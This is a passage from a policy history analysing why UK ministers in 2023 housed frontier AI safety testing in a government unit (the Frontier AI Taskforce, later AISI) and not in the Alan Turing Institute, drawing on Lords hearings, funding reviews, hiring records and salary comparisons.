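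Phillips gave the most direct account of the motive of anyone who had worked in No 10, but it does not match the announcements of March and April. Advisers may have worried about superintelligence, and ministers may have left those worries out of the announcements. But Phillips did not say how he knew what ministers had been thinking in March, and by October safety had become the official reason for the unit's work. He did not mention the Turing Institute. He wanted the government to set up an independent body to assess the risks of new models, so he apparently did not think a unit in a ministry was enough.

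People around Phillips had been developing their ideas before ministers announced the Taskforce. In February 2023, Blair and Hague published an earlier paper on science and technology that criticised how Britain ran its public laboratories. Someone who worked on that paper says in *AI policy proposals from Tony Blair and William Hague* that the team started thinking about a paper on AI as soon as the February one was out. The June report also cites essays that Phillips had already posted online. Ministers may well have heard some of these ideas before March, but that does not show they heard, or agreed with, a complaint about the Turing Institute.

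Public alarm probably did more than Blair and Hague's report to move ministers towards safety that summer. Hayward (2023) noted in *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?* that the government had promised light-touch regulation in March, but then began briefing that it would take a harder line after some scientists issued apocalyptic warnings. Sunak spoke of developing "safe AI" on 12 June, the day before Blair and Hague published their report.

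### The Lords hearing of 12 September 2023

Hogarth appeared before the Communications and Digital Select Committee eleven weeks into his job. He appeared with Jean Innes, who had joined the Turing Institute in July and introduced herself as its incoming chief executive, and Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had led the AI Council's April briefing. The fourth witness was Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company that releases open models. Brooks welcomed the Taskforce but wanted the government to support open models as well as study the most advanced ones, which would have suited his company.

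Hogarth said the Taskforce's core objective was state capacity, and he explained why using Innes's example of in vitro fertilisation. The first baby conceived this way was born in 1978, and Parliament passed a law on embryo research in 1990, after a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock had studied the subject. Hogarth thought Britain had handled the technology well because its public sector and universities understood the science. In AI, many leading researchers had left universities for companies that could give them far more computing power.

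The embryo case supports building expertise outside the companies, but not necessarily inside a ministry. Hogarth said that much of the knowledge in that case was in universities. A better-funded Turing Institute might have played the same role for AI. To justify putting the expertise in a ministry, Hogarth would have needed to show that researchers would return to public work only if the government employed them, and he did not try to.

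Hogarth illustrated his complaint about companies "marking their own homework" with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. OpenAI had published a system card, a document describing its safety tests and why it thought the model was fit to release. Hogarth thought the company had made an "earnest effort" but that the public could not go on relying on such efforts. He also said companies had been trying to judge their models' security risks without the state's experts. His unit was bringing the two groups together, including on its advisory board, where Bengio sat with the director of GCHQ.

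Hogarth recalled that his instructions were to "rapidly build out a research team". His account is good evidence of what ministers wanted in June, but it is less useful on the original decision, because they appointed him three months after they announced the unit.

Innes conceded to the committee that most cutting-edge work was happening in industrial laboratories and that therefore "we cannot do what we have always done". She said companies were spending so much on people and chips that public bodies had to make a "step change", but she did not say that this change had to happen in a ministry. She had worked in a government department herself and said it was hard to find people there who understood these issues. That is a reason to build expertise, but it also casts doubt on whether a ministry could do so easily.

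Lord Lipsey, a committee member, told Innes that people had long considered her institute the gold standard but that he had noticed growing criticism of its sense of direction. Innes said she did not accept the criticisms and pointed to the institute's partnership with MI5 and its work with the University of Exeter and the national air traffic service to make air traffic control more resilient and less polluting. Earlier in the session, she had described a project on online abuse and guidance on explaining AI decisions, which the institute wrote with the Information Commissioner. She also cited the institute's February 2023 strategy, which focused on a few large challenges.

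Innes's examples included no work on building or testing the largest models, so they did not answer Blair and Hague's complaint that the institute's latest strategy, presumably the one she was praising, hardly mentioned language models. Blair and Hague judged the institute by how close it was to the leading AI research, while Innes judged it by how useful it was to its partners. An institute could do well by her standard and still be a poor choice to test frontier models.

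### Lawrence's objections

Despite his complaints, Lawrence supported the Taskforce. He told the committee he had pressed for AI projects with sponsors "at the most senior levels of government", because he had seen at Amazon that new technology needed senior executives' backing. He worried more about what the government seemed to be overlooking.

He had been advising the government for seven years and considered himself at the frontier of the technology, so he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth talked about a lack of expertise in government. UKRI had about £7 billion a year, while the Taskforce had £100 million, which he understood to cover five years. Two research hubs, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and the other on responsible AI, were already receiving £30 million each in public money. He was "utterly confused" that these investments had received so little attention while the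 government was announcing a safety summit.

Lawrence and Hogarth meant different things by expertise. Hogarth wanted people who could adapt a frontier model and draw out its hidden abilities to judge, for example, how much it would help a hacker. Lawrence meant a broader knowledge of machine learning and how organisations use it. Britain could have had plenty of Lawrence's kind of expertise and still lacked enough people to run the tests Hogarth wanted.

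Lawrence also gave evidence against relying on existing funders. He recalled that machine learning researchers had struggled to win EPSRC grants in the field's early days because its system worked best for established communities. He said he would no longer be an academic without the European funding that had supported him. EPSRC was the Turing Institute's main public funder.

Lawrence also questioned how Britain applied the Haldane principle, the convention that researchers rather than ministers decide which research projects to fund. Ministers who wanted a research programme within weeks would have had to work around both that convention and a slow funder. Lawrence did not draw this conclusion himself, but his account of research funding is some of the best evidence from the hearing that a government unit was better suited to acting quickly.

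Lawrence's objection to a central unit came from management research on how organisations absorb outside ideas. An organisation can put specialists in the teams that will use a new technology, as Amazon did, or gather them in one central group. He said a central group takes in deep technical knowledge much faster but "really struggles to distribute" it to everyone else. This was a serious problem for a unit meant to improve public services, but it mattered less for one that tested models and warned ministers about them, because fewer people needed its results. Moving the work to the Turing Institute would not have solved this, since the institute was even further from the officials who ran public services.

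Lawrence also asked why work on security was not in the Ministry of Defence, and gave the example of a recent American task force. The Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dates the task force to 10 August and places it under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. He had also advised working with Britain's Five Eyes intelligence partners, especially Canada, because he thought the United States would ignore either country on its own.

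Nobody at the hearing gave Lawrence a reason for choosing DSIT over the Ministry of Defence. DSIT was seven months old, while the Ministry of Defence had experience of secret work. AI companies and academics may have been more willing to work with a science ministry, but Hogarth did not make that argument.

### Ethicists and the order of work

Some committee members thought the Taskforce was too narrow. Baroness Harding said its advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she reminded Hogarth that Warnock had been a philosopher. She did not see how he could build proper safeguards if he hired only AI researchers.

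Hogarth asked for patience and called the issue "a sequencing challenge". He said he was bringing in security experts as well as AI researchers, and had put a practising doctor on the board to represent the experience of patients and front-line staff. But he wanted to deal first with the cyber and biological attacks that people inside AI companies were warning about. He cited the WannaCry cyber attack, which had disrupted more than 80 NHS trusts and caused £90 million of damage. He had also learned from start-ups that trying to do everything at once tends to achieve nothing, and the summit was seven weeks away.

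The order in which the government took up AI problems affected which organisation looked suitable. If it had started with the work Innes described in her evidence, on misinformation, online abuse and explaining AI decisions, the Turing Institute would have been a natural partner, perhaps even the host. Starting with weapons and cyber attacks favoured a small specialist team close to the security services. Hogarth also expected the Taskforce to turn to the opportunities of AI once it understood the dangers, but it never did, because AISI did not inherit that work.

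### Whether ministers distrusted the Turing Institute

No minister is known to have said publicly in 2022 or 2023 that the government lacked confidence in the Turing Institute. The strongest sign of distrust is the Blair and Hague report, because one of its authors had worked in No 10 and probably still knew people there. At least one minister or adviser had very likely heard such criticism before June. But the authors were campaigning for a new laboratory that would take the institute's money, so they had a reason to describe it as beyond repair.

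The institute's defenders had reasons to be careful. Innes was two months into her job and sitting next to the Prime Minister's appointee, so she was unlikely to complain publicly that ministers had passed over the institute. Lawrence could speak more freely, but ministers had just closed the council whose networks he had recommended.

Innes's and Lawrence's concessions are therefore more informative than the positions they defended. Innes accepted that the old approach was not enough, and Lawrence accepted that a central team learns faster and that EPSRC had been slow to fund a new field. Both concessions support setting up something new, but they do not show that it had to be in a ministry or that ministers had lost faith in the institute.

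The government's later behaviour looks more like indifference to the Turing Institute than distrust of it. Two senior politicians, one from each main party, had publicly argued for ending the institute's AI work, but ministers did not act on this and the institute kept its core grant. Ministers may have doubted the institute but wanted to avoid a fight with its member universities. More probably, they had never considered it as a host for frontier AI safety work.

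## What reviews and publications show about the Turing Institute

The Turing Institute might have been able to do the work, even if ministers never considered it as a host. The best evidence comes from its publications in 2023 and two later reviews. In early 2023 the institute had little research on the largest language models, and its rules made quick decisions difficult. But it had good software engineers, partners in the security services and some researchers who understood the risks, and ministers could have paid it to develop what it lacked.

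### The strategy of March 2023

The Alan Turing Institute published a five-year strategy, *Turing 2.0*, in March 2023, the month ministers announced the Taskforce. This was probably the strategy that Innes praised to the Lords, although she dated it to February. In the main text and footnotes of the 66-page document, "large language models" appears once, "ChatGPT" twice and "foundation models" twice, while forecasts of Arctic sea ice come up in three separate places. Blair and Hague were right that the strategy hardly mentioned the technology.

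The institute's few references to language models were mostly hopeful. It was impressed that the models could write both poetry and computer code, and it thought ChatGPT gave a glimpse of how AI might help people with their jobs instead of replacing them. It listed misuse, bias and misleading claims among the problems that people should tackle before releasing AI. But it did not discuss testing language models for dangerous abilities.

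Counting words is a crude test, because the institute wrote the strategy for a general audience and did not name the Foundation Model programme it already had. The institute's priorities are better evidence. Its three "grand challenges" were health, the environment, and defence and national security. In each, researchers would mainly apply AI to a problem in another field. The institute would also do basic research on AI to support these challenges. One of its objectives was to expand this basic research, and it gave foundation models as an example. Its example of an emerging technology to watch was quantum computing.

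These priorities suited the Taskforce's original job better than its later one. The institute had experience of applying AI in public services. A dozen government departments had put its ethics guidance into practice, and it had worked on a system to predict which patients are likely to return to hospital. A lack of technical focus is therefore a better reason for keeping the work out of the institute in November than for ministers' choice in the spring.

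### Projects and papers

The institute worked on several hundred projects in the five years to 2023. For EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024), it chose five activities as its "Jewels in the Crown": its engineering research, its work on AI ethics and standards, its partnership with the security services, its short research sprints for doctoral students and its annual AI conference. The reviewers added five more: its software engineering and research tools groups, a handbook on good research practice, two areas of health research and the sea ice forecasts. None of the ten was about language models or testing general-purpose AI.

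This list shows what the institute's managers were proud of and what impressed the reviewers, but not everything its researchers knew. Most of the five years came before ChatGPT was released, when few institutions would have put language models at the top of such a list.

Counting the institute's papers by subject would be a better test, but it would be hard to do fairly. The institute's community included well over 500 researchers with links to universities, so a paper on language models by one of them might be better evidence about the university than about the institute. The EPSRC panel had a similar concern and asked the institute to make clear which papers by affiliated researchers it endorsed.

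### Research on the risks of AI

The institute's closest work to AISI's later cyber tests was at its AI for Cyber Defence research centre. Researchers there studied whether AI agents could defend computer networks, find weaknesses in ordinary software or help break codes. In its strategy, the institute said this research could change how people attack computer systems as well as how they defend them. But the centre concentrated on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulation. Its researchers' knowledge of cyber attacks would have helped them test language models, but they would still have had to learn how to draw out the hidden abilities of a model that someone else had trained.

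The institute's security centre, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), worked on policy. In August 2023 it published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023) with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks. The paper traced how harm could arise when developers design and train an AI system, when people start to use it, and as it spreads through society. It argued that if general-purpose AI kept improving quickly, governments might be unable to predict every danger from its later uses, and would therefore need to intervene while companies were still developing and releasing models.

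Janjeva and colleagues made recommendations that were close to some of AISI's later concerns. They wanted government, industry and civil society to design impact assessments for frontier systems before release, and to monitor the systems afterwards. They also wanted "red lines" to stop autonomous agents from controlling the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. But they were advising policymakers on what to require, and did not try to measure or compare the risks. They also complained that AI developers had long favoured forecasting risks and devising technical solutions over policies that could help immediately. That criticism is reasonable, but a testing unit needs people who want to do the technical work.

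In September the institute gave written evidence to the Lords inquiry into large language models. Its researchers warned that criminals and hostile groups could use the models to commit fraud, carry out cyber attacks, spread disinformation and get information about building weapons. They did not expect a major technical breakthrough within three years, but they thought nobody could predict what larger models would be able to do. They also said the abilities of new models would be hard to assess without more work on evaluation tests.

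The Alan Turing Institute asked for academics to have early access to frontier models, and pointed out that most AI expertise outside industry was in universities, not in government. This was a good argument for giving outside researchers a larger role. But the Institute did not ask to test the models itself, and it suggested that companies send information about their models to a central government body.

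By the summer of 2023, some of the institute's researchers understood the risks well. Both documents came months after ministers created the Taskforce, and neither reported a test of a frontier model. The institute could have helped to decide what to test and what to do about the results, but it had shown much less ability to run the tests.

### The EPSRC review

EPSRC's review covers the period when ministers made their choice. Nick Jennings, the head of Loughborough University, chaired the eight-member panel, which included two people from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and an adviser from EPSRC. Between May and December 2023, the panel studied documents from the institute and interviewed about 60 people. Auditors from UKRI separately examined the institute's governance and spending.

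The interviewees included Yarin Gal of the Taskforce and an official from GCHQ, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The panel judged the institute's general performance and plans, and did not set out to assess whether it could test frontier models. EPSRC was not neutral, since it paid the core grant and had a seat on the institute's board, but the panel was willing to criticise EPSRC's funding arrangements.

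The EPSRC panel thought highly of much of the research. It praised the institute's work with the national air traffic service, which had produced an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials. It also said no university and few companies could match the institute's software engineering and research tools groups. A frontier testing unit needs people like these because much of its work is writing software that runs thousands of tests and records the results.

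The panel mainly criticised how the institute made decisions. The founders' agreement involved the board in operational decisions and gave every board member a veto, which had sometimes made change slow and difficult. The founding universities kept this power although they no longer paid towards the institute's core costs. Other universities felt excluded, and some saw the institute as a competitor for grants.

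Some government departments trusted the institute's advice, but officials elsewhere in government told the panel that it could not always respond in the way or at the speed they needed. Nobody had defined how the institute should advise ministers or do research for them.

The two audits were more measured. The governance auditors gave "moderate assurance", the rating for a system that needs some improvements, and thought the institute had good arrangements overall. The spending auditors gave only "limited assurance". Staff had not filled in timesheets consistently, so the auditors could not confirm that the hours charged to UKRI projects matched the hours worked.

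### How these faults would have affected a safety programme

The institute had no defined role in relation to government. If ministers had asked it in the spring of 2023 to start testing frontier models, officials would first have had to agree who would choose the tests, who would see the results and whether the institute could refuse an urgent job. The EPSRC panel thought that advising government quickly would take different staffing and a different way of working.

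A single board member could then have vetoed the plan, so officials would have had to win over all of them. A university's representative might have worried about secret research or about diverting the institute from its new strategy. The panel saw a possible tension between the institute's defence partnerships and its commitment to responsible innovation, and testing whether AI could help someone build a weapon might well have raised the same issue. There is no evidence that any board member would have objected.

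Short-term funding would also have made safety research difficult. EPSRC had paid the core grant one year at a time for the previous couple of years, and the panel found that this had stopped the institute from planning far ahead or starting longer programmes without considerable risk. If the institute had used the core grant for safety research, it would have had to promise people several years' work without knowing whether it could pay them.

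Other faults would have made the programme less focused, though they might not have delayed its start. The institute had not said which existing projects it would drop to make room for its new strategy, so a safety team would probably have had to compete with health, environmental and defence projects for the same software engineers. Poor records would have made it harder for ministers to see how much of their money was spent on safety.

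The institute had no single process for assuring the quality of its advice and technology, so it would also have needed a better way of checking its results. A company told that its model was dangerous would probably dispute the finding, and ministers would need to know that someone had checked it thoroughly. Without a common process, two groups linked to the institute might have reached different conclusions about the same model.

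A separately funded programme could have avoided some of these problems. The institute had already run one on engineering, with £10 million from the Lloyd's Register Foundation. During the pandemic it set up a laboratory with the Royal Statistical Society to answer the government's questions about Covid-19. The governance auditors thought it generally managed large grant programmes well. With several years of funding and its own director, a safety programme would not have depended on the core grant or had to compete so hard for staff. But it would still have needed the board's approval, and the government would still have had to decide what it wanted from the institute.

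Ministers could also have insisted on reform first. The panel gave the institute its draft findings in September 2023, and the institute had new articles of association about five months later, by February 2024. At that pace, a demand for reform in March 2023 might have produced new rules by August, a little over two months before the safety summit. That would have been too late for ministers who wanted a research team working by the summer, but early enough for the institute to be a possible host for a permanent body.

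### The later reviews and the institute's new purpose

The EPSRC panel recommended giving the institute at least £15 million a year for another five years if it met four conditions, on its governance, strategy, business plan and finances. The Chancellor had already announced £100 million for the institute when UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* appeared. This was more than the panel's five-year minimum of £75 million and equal to the Taskforce's starting budget. Ministers would probably have given less if they had lost all confidence in the institute.

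UKRI's second review was harsher. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, which UKRI published in April 2026, reported clear evidence of scientific excellence but called strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers wanted the institute to have a single mission, with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also asked for clearer priorities, stronger governance and the return of outside scientific advice. UKRI gave only a short account of their reasons, so their verdict is harder to assess than the EPSRC panel's.

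UKRI criticised the institute on alignment and value for money, a narrower verdict than the headline of UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute deemed 'unsatisfactory' in review* (2026) suggested. UKRI asked the institute for a plan by September, to be followed by an independent assessment. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money.

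The 2026 reviewers also judged the institute against a different purpose. In 2023 the EPSRC panel thought the institute's three challenges were right for the next five years, but two years later ministers told the institute to concentrate on defence and security. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records Lord Vallance telling Parliament in September 2025 that the institute still had to move away from "a broad portfolio of projects". An institute following the strategy its funder had supported in 2023 could easily look badly aligned by 2026.

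The EPSRC panel had already raised a similar concern about breadth when it asked which older projects would stop. UKRI's 2026 recommendations do not mention testing frontier models, which had been AISI's job for more than two years. The review is therefore weak evidence about how well the Turing Institute would have tested them in 2023.

### What ministers could have known in 2023

The reviews can show that a weakness existed when ministers made their choice, but not that ministers knew about it or acted on it. Some of the best-known criticisms also concern faults that appeared later.

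| Weakness | When it existed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoes for every board member | From the institute's early years until it rewrote its rules in early 2024 | EPSRC |
| Core funding for one year at a time | The couple of years before the 2023 review | EPSRC |
| Slow responses to some departments | By 2023 | EPSRC |
| Little emphasis on large language models | March 2023 | Alan Turing Institute |
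| No outside scientific advice | Apparently after 2023, when the institute still had a science advisory group | UKRI |
| Poor fit with a mission centred on defence | After ministers changed the mission in 2025 | UKRI |

Staff complaints and later changes of leadership also came after the decision, so they cannot help to explain it.

The panel held its first meeting on 10 May 2023, two months after ministers announced the Taskforce, so its findings cannot have influenced that announcement. But EPSRC's representative on the board must have known about the vetoes, and EPSRC had chosen to pay the grant a year at a time. Ministers could have learned this through UKRI and DSIT, but nothing published shows that they did.

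The findings could have influenced the November decision to make AISI permanent, because the Turing's leaders had received the draft criticisms by then. EPSRC approved the first version of the full review on 31 October, two days before the Taskforce became AISI. Officials working on AISI may therefore have heard that the Turing was slow and hard to govern. But the final review contains no sign that anyone had planned the two bodies together. The panel listed AISI among the organisations with which the Turing had no agreed relationship, and asked for a clear statement of who did what.

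The public mostly learned of the findings much later. Times Higher Education published *Alan Turing Institute governance 'not fit for purpose'* on 24 April 2024, more than a year after ministers announced the Taskforce. Anyone reading about the vetoes then could easily have assumed they were why ministers had passed over the institute.

Some critics think the trouble began much earlier. Chalmers (2025), a writer on technology policy, blamed the coalition government of 2010 to 2015 for handing science policy to universities, research councils and other interested parties instead of building important capabilities itself. The EPSRC panel's account of the founding agreement gives his argument some support. But he was writing in August 2025, after ministers had publicly clashed with the institute, when the flaws in its design were easier to see than in March 2023.

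### What the institute had the money to do

The institute's defenders can fairly reply that nobody had asked or paid it to build frontier models. Its core grant was £15 million a year. According to the EPSRC panel, this had to cover rent, computers, managers' salaries and other running costs, as well as part of the research. On the AI Council subgroup's higher estimate, training GPT-3, already an old model by 2023, would have cost more than half of a year's grant. Most of the institute's other income came from partners who wanted particular projects. The panel said that advising government on a large scale would take a higher-level mandate and "significant additional funds".

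This reply is strong about building models, but less so about testing them. The Taskforce's partners ARC Evals and Apollo Research tested models without building frontier models of their own. The institute also did not need a minister's permission to study how people might misuse language models. In March 2023 it decided to concentrate on other things. That was reasonable for a body with a wide public purpose, especially as ministers did not make safety research a priority until June, but it left the institute with less experience to offer when they did.

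DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, while the institute had hundreds of researchers and a respected engineering group. If ministers had only wanted the organisation with more technical knowledge, they would have chosen the institute. But both would have needed to recruit specialists in testing the largest models, so the comparison depended heavily on which could hire them sooner.

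## Speed of hiring and pay

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT employed one frontier AI researcher. He had ten by September, and AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. Civil service rules on recruitment and pay usually slow this kind of hiring. The government had to free its own unit from these rules, which the Turing Institute, as a charity, did not have to follow.

### How the team grew

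Ministers announced the Taskforce on 13 March 2023, but it had almost no technical staff for three months. When Hogarth arrived, the researcher already there was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April to advise Donelan. On 12 September, Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that he had ten people with "real frontier expertise", from PhD level to professors.

Hogarth preferred to count the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI. His third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), gave that figure alongside a headcount. Later headcounts come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its job advert *Research Director*, and DSIT's annual report for 2025-26.

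| Date | People | Years of experience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 researcher | 3 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| September 2023 | 10 experts | Over 50 | Communications and Digital Select Committee; Frontier AI Taskforce |
| October 2023 | No figure | 150 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 technical researchers | 168 | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers | No figure | AI Security Institute |
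| By August 2025 | About 100 technical staff | No figure | AI Security Institute |
| 2025-26 | Over 100 technical staff | No figure | DSIT |

On these figures, the team added nearly one expert a week in Hogarth's first 11 weeks. The pace slowed to just over one a fortnight until May 2024, then rose to just over one a week until the summer of 2025. The later pace may look faster than it was, because "technical staff" probably includes software engineers and others whom Hogarth would not have counted among his first ten experts.

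The October 2023 report said the research team's capacity had tripled in seven weeks. Hogarth probably meant the team's total years of experience, since tripling a team of ten would have produced about 30 people, and he had only 23 three months later. Hiring a few professors can raise that total quickly.

Hogarth said in September 2023 that he planned to make the team ten times bigger again, which took about two years by headcount. AISI has kept reporting "over 100" technical staff since then, so either growth has slowed sharply or nobody has updated the number. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with more than 100 technical staff alone.

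### Where the recruits came from

By September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce's team included people who had worked at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and AI risk research groups. Its research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, helped plan the research and returned to academic work after six months. The Taskforce also arranged for the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to join on secondment.

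In borrowing academics part-time, the Taskforce began by doing what the Turing Institute already did.

The best-known recruits from AI companies came later. Jade Leung, who had led work at OpenAI on how to govern very advanced AI, joined in October 2023 and became AISI's chief technology officer in spring 2024. In February 2024, Hogarth announced that Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, was joining as a research director, along with Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a possible recruit had doubted the Taskforce would ever get someone like Irving. Ministers had the same reason to doubt it when they chose a government unit in spring 2023, so they could not have relied on its later success in recruiting such people.

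None of these announcements named anyone as coming from the Turing Institute. Some of the academics may have held its part-time fellowships, but nothing suggests that the Taskforce drew heavily on the institute's own engineers.

The unit's directors have mostly come from government. Ilott came from Downing Street. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont would succeed him in 2025. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont was returning to GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and start-up founder who had helped set up the AI Security Institute, would replace him. A ministry could easily find people who knew how to get decisions from Whitehall, whereas the Turing Institute would have had to borrow them.

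Keeping people has been harder than hiring them. In October 2023, Hogarth announced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social effects of AI, as a research director, but she had stepped back by February. By November 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page listed Irving and Gal as former staff.

### How a ministry hired them

Departments normally have to fill civil service posts through fair and open competition. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how AISI recruited under this power.

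AISI approached the Commission in 2024. It wanted people who were used to starting work about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the team had to start quickly to meet an urgent strategic goal, and that the rest of government lacked people with the necessary skills.

The Commission agreed to try "class approvals", which give a department permission in advance to make several appointments of a particular type. AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it appointed. The Commission began with a small number of posts, allowed more as AISI's reporting improved, and later offered the same approach to other organisations.

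The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointments between April and October 2025, all to temporary 24-month posts. Pay Band 2 is normally the level of a director, who might run a large part of a department, but the list includes research and software engineers. The Commission counts people by salary as well as grade, so many of these recruits were probably specialists on a director's pay. The list leaves out more junior appointments and names withheld for confidentiality, so AISI may have hired many more people this way.

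The Civil Service Commission was describing its own success, and it did not say how long AISI took to hire anyone. AISI probably took longer than the industry's one week. Its technical candidates now submit a CV and a statement, take one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews.

Class approvals also came too late to help hire the first ten experts. In 2023 the Taskforce had to use the options it already had, including secondments, part-time academics and outside contractors. Hogarth's contacts helped too. After a trip to the San Francisco area that autumn, he wrote in the Taskforce's second report that AI researchers had been urging people they knew to join. He added that some had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote the unit's work.

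The Prime Minister's support made the offer more attractive and gave Hogarth a capable director, Ilott, known for building teams. The work was still hard, and in the AI Security Institute's fourth report Hogarth left readers to imagine "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

### What AISI and the Turing Institute pay

AISI gets round civil service pay scales by adding a "technical talent allowance" to a normal salary. An AISI job advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, listed total pay of £145,000 at the top level, made up of a £68,770 basic salary and a £76,230 allowance. The lowest of the five levels paid between £65,000 and £75,000. AISI also pays 28.97% of the basic salary into a pension, which would add about £20,000 at the top level.

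The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's pay limit was still £145,000 for everyone except senior leaders. In October 2026, the Alan Turing Institute offered between £96,000 and £115,000 for a senior scientific post, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, whose holder would lead a team, set its research programme and help raise money for it. AISI could therefore pay an individual specialist £30,000 more than the top of the institute's range for that post.

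The institute's post was permanent, while AISI's exceptional appointments lasted two years, so some people might have preferred the institute's terms. But these figures do not support the idea that a charity necessarily pays better than a ministry. Neither organisation's 2023 salaries for comparable posts are available, so the difference could have been smaller or reversed when ministers made their choice.

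Both salaries are far below what AI companies offer. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. The New York Times found that many AISI staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco.

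People who give up that much money are unlikely to choose between two British employers because of a £30,000 difference. They probably care more about what they will be able to do. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that the Taskforce could not compete on pay but could "compete on mission". He also worried about prestige and the chance to learn, which companies could offer along with the money.

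*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI has succeeded in bringing top technical people into government on lower pay. It relies on the Civil Service Commission's account, so it does not independently confirm it. The names of the recruits are better evidence, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they would have joined the Turing Institute for the same work and pay.

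### Two sums of £100 million

The Taskforce's £100 million lasted a much shorter time than the Turing Institute's £100 million. Lawrence had understood that the Taskforce's money would cover five years, but the AI Security Institute's budget has been much larger than that implies. Its *About* page gives the budget as £66 million a year, and at that rate £100 million would last about 18 months. The Turing Institute's 2024 grant covered five years, or £20 million a year.

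The New York Times reported AISI's total public funding as £360 million but did not say how many years that covered. At £66 million a year, it would take about five and a half years to spend, so the total probably includes funding for future years.

Salaries account for a small share of AISI's budget. If it paid 100 technical staff the full £145,000 each, it would spend £14.5 million a year before pensions and taxes, less than a quarter of the total. Testing models also takes computers, outside contractors and people to run the organisation.

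A technical team of that size would have used up almost all of the Turing Institute's £15 million core grant in 2023, but the first ten experts would have cost only about £1.5 million a year at the same rate. The institute could not have built today's AISI from its existing money, but ministers could have paid it to start a small team for a fraction of what they gave the Taskforce.

### The same programme at the Turing Institute

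If ministers had asked the Turing Institute on 13 March 2023 to build a team of ten frontier AI experts, officials would have had to agree the work with the institute and its funders, then write a new grant or change the old one. The trustees would have had to approve the plan, and lawyers to draw up contracts, before hiring could begin.

Published dates show that Hogarth was appointed 14 weeks after the Taskforce was announced, and that the Taskforce had ten experts 11 weeks after that. The institute's figures, also in weeks, are rough estimates.

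| Step | Taskforce (sourced) | Turing Institute, ordinary process (estimated) | Turing Institute, with the Prime Minister's backing (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the job and the grant | Within the 14 weeks below | 8–12 | 2–4 |
| Get the trustees' approval | No trustees | 4–8 | 1–2 |
| Sign contracts | Within the 14 weeks below | 4–8 | 1–3 |
| Find a leader | 14 | 14, during the steps above | 14, during the steps above |
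| Hire ten experts | 11 | 12–20 | 11–16 |
| **Total weeks** | **25** | **28–48** | **25–30** |
| Get security clearance, where a post needs it | No figure | 8–16, after hiring | 8–16, after hiring |

Under its ordinary process, the institute would have had its team in place between late September 2023 and February 2024. The safety summit began on 1 November, so ministers would have been taking a serious risk that the team would not be ready in time. With the Prime Minister's backing, the institute might have had the team ready between early September and early October, at worst a few weeks behind the Taskforce.

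The estimates of approval time are the least certain. Boards often meet only every two or three months, but a chair can call a special meeting within days if a minister is waiting. The delay would then have depended on whether a board member used the veto that EPSRC's reviewers later criticised. The institute later took five months to change its rules, which gives some idea of how long a disputed decision might have taken.

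Contracts could have moved faster than the table suggests, because officials might have found a short cut for the institute, like the existing supplier agreement the Taskforce used for its cyber work. Hiring could easily have been slower than it suggests, because many academics have to give their universities several months' notice. The Taskforce faced that problem too, and dealt with it partly by letting people keep their university jobs.

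Security clearance would probably have taken about as long at the Turing Institute as in a ministry. The AI Security Institute says that some posts do not need it, and that the common Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain. A researcher arriving from California would have had the same difficulty with that requirement at either employer, and either could have given them unclassified work to begin with.

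### Whether the institute could have had the same freedoms

Ministers could have given the Turing Institute most of the Taskforce's advantages. The institute did not need the Civil Service Commission's permission to hire quickly. It could already borrow academics, and ministers could have funded £145,000 salaries through a separate grant. Its trustees might have disliked paying safety researchers far more than colleagues working on health or the environment, but AISI has a similar pay gap between its technical specialists and other civil servants.

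The Taskforce's first months also suggest that being in a ministry was not enough to make hiring fast. It had been part of DSIT since March, with a £100 million budget from April, yet by June the department still had only Rajkumar. Hiring sped up once Hogarth had arrived with orders to build a research team and the summit had set a deadline. Any new unit needs time to get started, so this evidence is not conclusive. But the unit stayed in the same department, while Downing Street gave it considerably more attention after June.

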